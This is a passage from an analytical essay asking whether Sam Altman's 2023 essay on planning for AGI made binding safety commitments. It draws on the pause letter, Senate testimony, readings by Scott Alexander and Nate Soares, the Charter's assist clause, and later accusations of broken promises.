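Some prominent signatories didn't expect the labs to comply. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, admitted this in June. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate subcommittee in May that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He had signed mainly to draw attention to the problem, and wanted developers to hold back mass deployment until they had good safety cases. Musk and Marcus are therefore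 unlikely to have thought that Altman's sentence obliged OpenAI to pause.

The letter was therefore a fair use of the essay. It did stretch Altman's agreement a little, but it accused OpenAI of no breach.

### Altman's reply

Altman answered the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Fox News, he agreed with parts of its argument and cited OpenAI's months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release, but he didn't think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". The Decoder (2023) reported that he denied OpenAI was training GPT-5 and said it would not start "for some time". He also complained that the letter ignored safety issues in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

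None of these reported remarks disputes the quotation. Altman objected to the remedy and to its lack of detail. The letter does lack detail, since it doesn't say how to measure whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4. In its FAQ, the institute suggested a threshold of training compute but gave no figure. Altman was no more precise in the essay, where he wrote that governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale".

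Altman gave a fuller answer in May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether he would pause for six months. (The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* runs the answer into Hawley's question, so it appears under the senator's name.) Altman said the letter's framing was wrong. He said audits, red-teaming and "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training" were what mattered, not a pause of fixed length, and he asked what developers would do after the six months. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and have to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

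The institute had written "now", and Altman's answer amounted to "not yet", which the essay's wording allowed. But in the same answer he said that standards before training matter, without the essay's qualifier "at some point". He may not have meant much by it, because he was speaking off the cuff and went straight on to the standards OpenAI had used for deploying GPT-4. Even so, this answer gives critics better evidence of inconsistency over review before training than the essay does.

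Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. The company therefore expected to do roughly what the letter asked during that period, but it was free to change its mind, and nobody outside could check. The letter had called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every major developer.

At the same hearing he went beyond the licensing and testing in his written testimony and said he would also require independent audits. Experts from outside both the company and the licensing agency would say whether a model complied with stated safety thresholds. These spoken answers are much closer to the essay than the written testimony is. They also strengthen OpenAI's claim that it kept its promise to say more in 2023 about audits. Almost all the other support for that claim comes from one clause in the beta Preparedness Framework.

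Two weeks later Altman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a request to stop a particular activity needs more detail than a statement about priorities. Still, the statement Altman signed required nothing of OpenAI, unlike the letter he rejected.

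Altman's testimony at a Senate hearing in May 2025 is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2023. In the introduction to its transcript, Tech Policy Press reports that he said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if developers had to vet their systems before releasing them. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he said he didn't think it was necessary, though it could be helpful.

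A company can consistently favour audits and oppose a law requiring them, and Altman's essay didn't mention a law. The same defence doesn't cover his 2023 testimony, in which he told senators he would require tests and audits. He was entitled to change his mind, but he owed the public an explanation because he had used his earlier view to present OpenAI as a company that wanted oversight. OpenAI changed direction again in September 2026, when it asked for mandatory national rules. A charge of inconsistency on this point would be fair, although it would rest mainly on the two hearings.

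### What Alexander called a commitment

Scott Alexander gave two different accounts of how binding the essay was in his Astral Codex Ten post. He first wrote that OpenAI had added "things that look like commitments". He thought people could enforce some of these in the court of public opinion and others potentially in a court of law. At the end, he wrote that the document "represents a commitment to move from safety laggard to safety model".

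The first description is accurate. The second isn't, if "commitment" means something OpenAI could breach, because nobody could say when OpenAI had to become a safety model or what that would require. Alexander was probably expressing a hope about the company's direction. He had just offered an admittedly speculative story in which Microsoft's trouble with the Bing chatbot made OpenAI more receptive to safety researchers, and said that even a little truth in it would be encouraging. Anyone who cites his last sentence to prove that OpenAI broke a commitment is relying on Alexander's words, not Altman's.

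His comparison with ExxonMobil comes closest to the charge of evasion, but its point is slightly different. He objects that the oil company in his example makes "firm commitments that people can hold them to" which start only when climate change becomes a real threat. This fits Altman's sentence on training review and compute quite well, but fits the rest of the essay less well. Altman did not postpone audits, since his opinion on them applied to any new system, and he claimed that OpenAI was already becoming more cautious.

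Alexander summarized the essay as saying that OpenAI would "do everything right" at some indefinite point when it decided that AI was a threat. This is too harsh about the delay, and it credits Altman with a promise to do everything right, which he never made.

Alexander considered whether the comparison was fair. Carbon emissions do harm continuously, while early chatbots may do almost none, so an AI company has a better excuse for waiting than an oil company. He replied that harmless chatbots still speed up the whole field and leave alignment researchers less time. As a rough illustration, he noted that the expected date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in a year, though he thought this was probably an overreaction. If his reply is right, the comparison is fair, because OpenAI was adding to the danger it meant to deal with later.

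Alexander also recalled FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in fraud a few months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had published many well-written statements of good intentions too. That is a reason to give such statements little weight in general, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI. Alexander seems to have understood this, because he raised dishonesty only as a possibility and said he was trying to resist the cynical conclusion.

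### The reminder about the Charter

The promise Alexander took most seriously was the clause on assisting a rival, which Altman had cited as a safeguard. It comes from the Charter, not the essay itself. Alexander called the clause "a great start" and asked for plans with exact conditions for activating it. In his post, he set a reminder for 1 March 2024 to "check if this ever went anywhere".

The clause still stood, but OpenAI had by then published no plan for applying it. That wasn't a breach, because nobody had shown that a suitable rival was close to AGI, and OpenAI had never promised the plans Alexander wanted.

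In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation based on secret memos by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, it argued that the company had systematically abandoned its safety-first mission, and it also described a Microsoft veto over the assist clause. If Microsoft still had that veto in February 2023, Altman presented the clause as a safeguard without mentioning that OpenAI's largest investor could block its use. Critics could then object that he misled readers about a fact, without having to prove that he broke a promise, and that would be a worse charge than any Alexander made.

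The blog post *Their principles* is less careful and gets the clause wrong. It treats Altman's principles of April 2026 as a new version of the 2018 Charter and presents the clause as dropped in the revision. The new principles do omit the clause, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's site in September 2026 with the clause intact. The post also calls iterative deployment a new organising concept, although Altman had built much of his essay around it three years earlier.

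### Soares on words and actions

Soares praised several of Altman's sentences, writing "hooray" beside the passage about treating the risks as existential. But he warned that approving of a sentence did not mean he thought OpenAI's corporate culture had absorbed it. He thought the company was on track to get everyone killed rather than to live up to the essay's "admirable phrases". He wrote that actions were what ultimately mattered, though he hoped that endorsing the ideas in public would make OpenAI more likely to act on them.

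This is a fair prediction of inconsistency. Soares published Altman's final wording next to his own comments, noted where he agreed, and never called an opinion a promise. The prediction was partly right. OpenAI dropped its auditing clause and kept training its strongest models without outside approval, but it also paused training twice in 2026 and cancelled a release.

His standard is hard to apply, however. Altman's commitment to act as if the risks were existential didn't specify what a company should do, and Soares and Altman disagreed about that. Soares thought continued work on stronger models was probably making things worse, while Altman thought releasing successive models was part of the caution, so each could see the same release as confirming his view.

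### Later readers and Altman's sincerity

In later online discussions, people worried about AI risk used the essay as evidence about Altman. One writer thought that others at OpenAI, mainly its safety team, had heavily inspired the text, and worried that these people had since lost influence. The same writer noted that Toner and McCauley, two of the reviewers Altman thanked, had left OpenAI's board. Another thought Altman had oversold his relationship with the reviewers, because Soares had sent comments but got no discussion in return.

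One participant considered three explanations for the essay: Altman believed what he wrote, he wrote it to please people or relieve pressure, or someone else wrote it and he barely noticed what he was signing. Soares says Altman sent him the draft himself and changed sentences after reading his comments, which makes the last explanation unlikely. The public evidence doesn't show which of the other two is right. The participant already thought Altman had a long record of insincerity and admitted having little hope of judging this case. Someone who starts from that suspicion will read the essay as insincere and shouldn't count that reading as further proof of insincerity.

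The complaint about the reviewers is partly fair. Altman thanked them only for "reviewing drafts", which was true, but naming well-known critics of AI companies among them makes the essay look more widely accepted than it may have been. He could have added that the reviewers did not necessarily agree with him.

Altman's sincerity doesn't affect the charge of breach. A company is bound by a promise even if it didn't mean it, and sincerity doesn't turn an opinion into a promise. Who inspired the essay doesn't affect the charge either. If the safety team inspired it and then left, that might explain why OpenAI's conduct changed, but the company still published the text as its own. Sincerity matters mainly to the charge of evasion, because a critic making that charge would have to show that Altman was insincere.

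### Accusations of broken promises since 2024

Critics have accused OpenAI outright of breaking promises, but the prominent accusations concern other, more definite promises.

The clearest charge that OpenAI broke a safety commitment concerns Superalignment, a team it set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly committed 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. In May 2024, as the team broke up, about six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total allocation never came close to 20 per cent. If they were right, this commitment supports a charge of breach much better than anything in the essay, because OpenAI named the recipient and the amount. The nearest statement in the essay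 is Altman's view that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, for which he gave no number.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of documents and testimony. Fortune (2025) describes it as questioning both the company's leaders and its overall commitment to safety. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement of the report, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), accuses Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and warns that OpenAI's restructuring would weaken its legal obligations. Neither accusation depends on treating the essay as a promise, since the first is about what Altman told his directors and the second is about company law.

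Not For Private Gain had an even stronger basis for its criticism in September 2026. It judged OpenAI by the agreements the company had signed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and argued that the nonprofit must answer for how it handled a "novel and dangerous incident", including how quickly the company resumed training after a partial fix. It said the attorneys general had secured commitments about exactly this kind of decision, so its criticism doesn't depend on what Altman meant in 2023.

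Other critics have asked for new rules. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute called AVERI to campaign for outside audits of the leading developers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the latest incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He thought expanding the law would be more durable than the voluntary framework OpenAI had announced for disclosing such incidents.

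Few critics therefore treat the tentative essay as a binding promise, as some complain they do. When critics allege a breach, they usually cite a number or a signed agreement.

### How far people could rely on the essay

The best case for holding OpenAI to the essay starts with how the company presented it. OpenAI called it its plan for AGI, and Altman named the essay's senior reviewers. He published it as politicians were beginning to discuss AI regulation, and in May he cited it to the Senate as evidence of OpenAI's caution.

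The reassurance seems to have had some effect. At the hearing, Marcus, a critic of the company, told senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part in rule-making. Both were responding mainly to Altman in person. Their remarks also don't show that legislators regulated less because they trusted him, since he was asking them for a licensing agency at the time. But a company that benefits from a reputation for caution can't easily say that nobody should have taken its statements seriously.

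A useful comparison is promissory estoppel, an American legal doctrine under which a court can enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. The doctrine applies only if there was a promise. A court would struggle to say what "at some point, it may be important" obliges OpenAI to do now, however much a reader relied on those words.

That wording is the first argument for giving OpenAI latitude. Altman also warned that progress "could hit a wall" and that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, and he gave examples of the company changing its mind. Latitude also has a practical benefit, because if critics treat every tentative opinion as a broken promise, companies will stop publishing such opinions and outsiders will know less about their plans. Some early readers who disagreed with much of the essay still praised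 Altman for setting out his views.

OpenAI deserves much more latitude for changing its mind than for staying silent about it. Readers in 2023 could reasonably expect OpenAI to hold the opinions it published, describe itself accurately, and say so if it abandoned a view it had used to win trust. They had no grounds to expect a review of training by any particular date. By this standard, OpenAI did nothing wrong in deciding that a clause on auditing was premature, but it should not have removed the clause without telling anyone.

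### Whether the wording was evasive

Some evidence supports the charge of evasion. OpenAI wrote "we commit" in its Charter, so it could make explicit commitments when it wanted to. Most of Altman's safety statements in the essay are opinions or intentions, which OpenAI could not breach whatever it did. He hedged most heavily on outside review and limits on compute, where firm commitments would have burdened OpenAI most.

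Two details suggest that Altman wasn't trying to write an essay that could never be used against him. He included the phrase "later this year", and he made the sentence on changing OpenAI's plans more specific, though also narrower, after Soares called it vague. The uncertainty was also real. In February 2023 there was no agreed method for testing whether a model was dangerous, so it would have been difficult to say what a reviewer should check before training.

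Nobody has shown that Altman chose vague words to escape blame. The weaker complaint, that OpenAI got credit for sentences that required very little of it, is mostly right. Alexander thanked the company for them, and Soares cheered. But the sentences also brought OpenAI some pressure, because within a month the pause letter quoted one of them back at the company, with thousands of signatures.

Altman could have avoided much of the suspicion by giving even one example of an event that would require outside review. By December 2023 OpenAI had worked out thresholds for its own decisions about training, so it could at least have said then which of them, if any, should require outside review.
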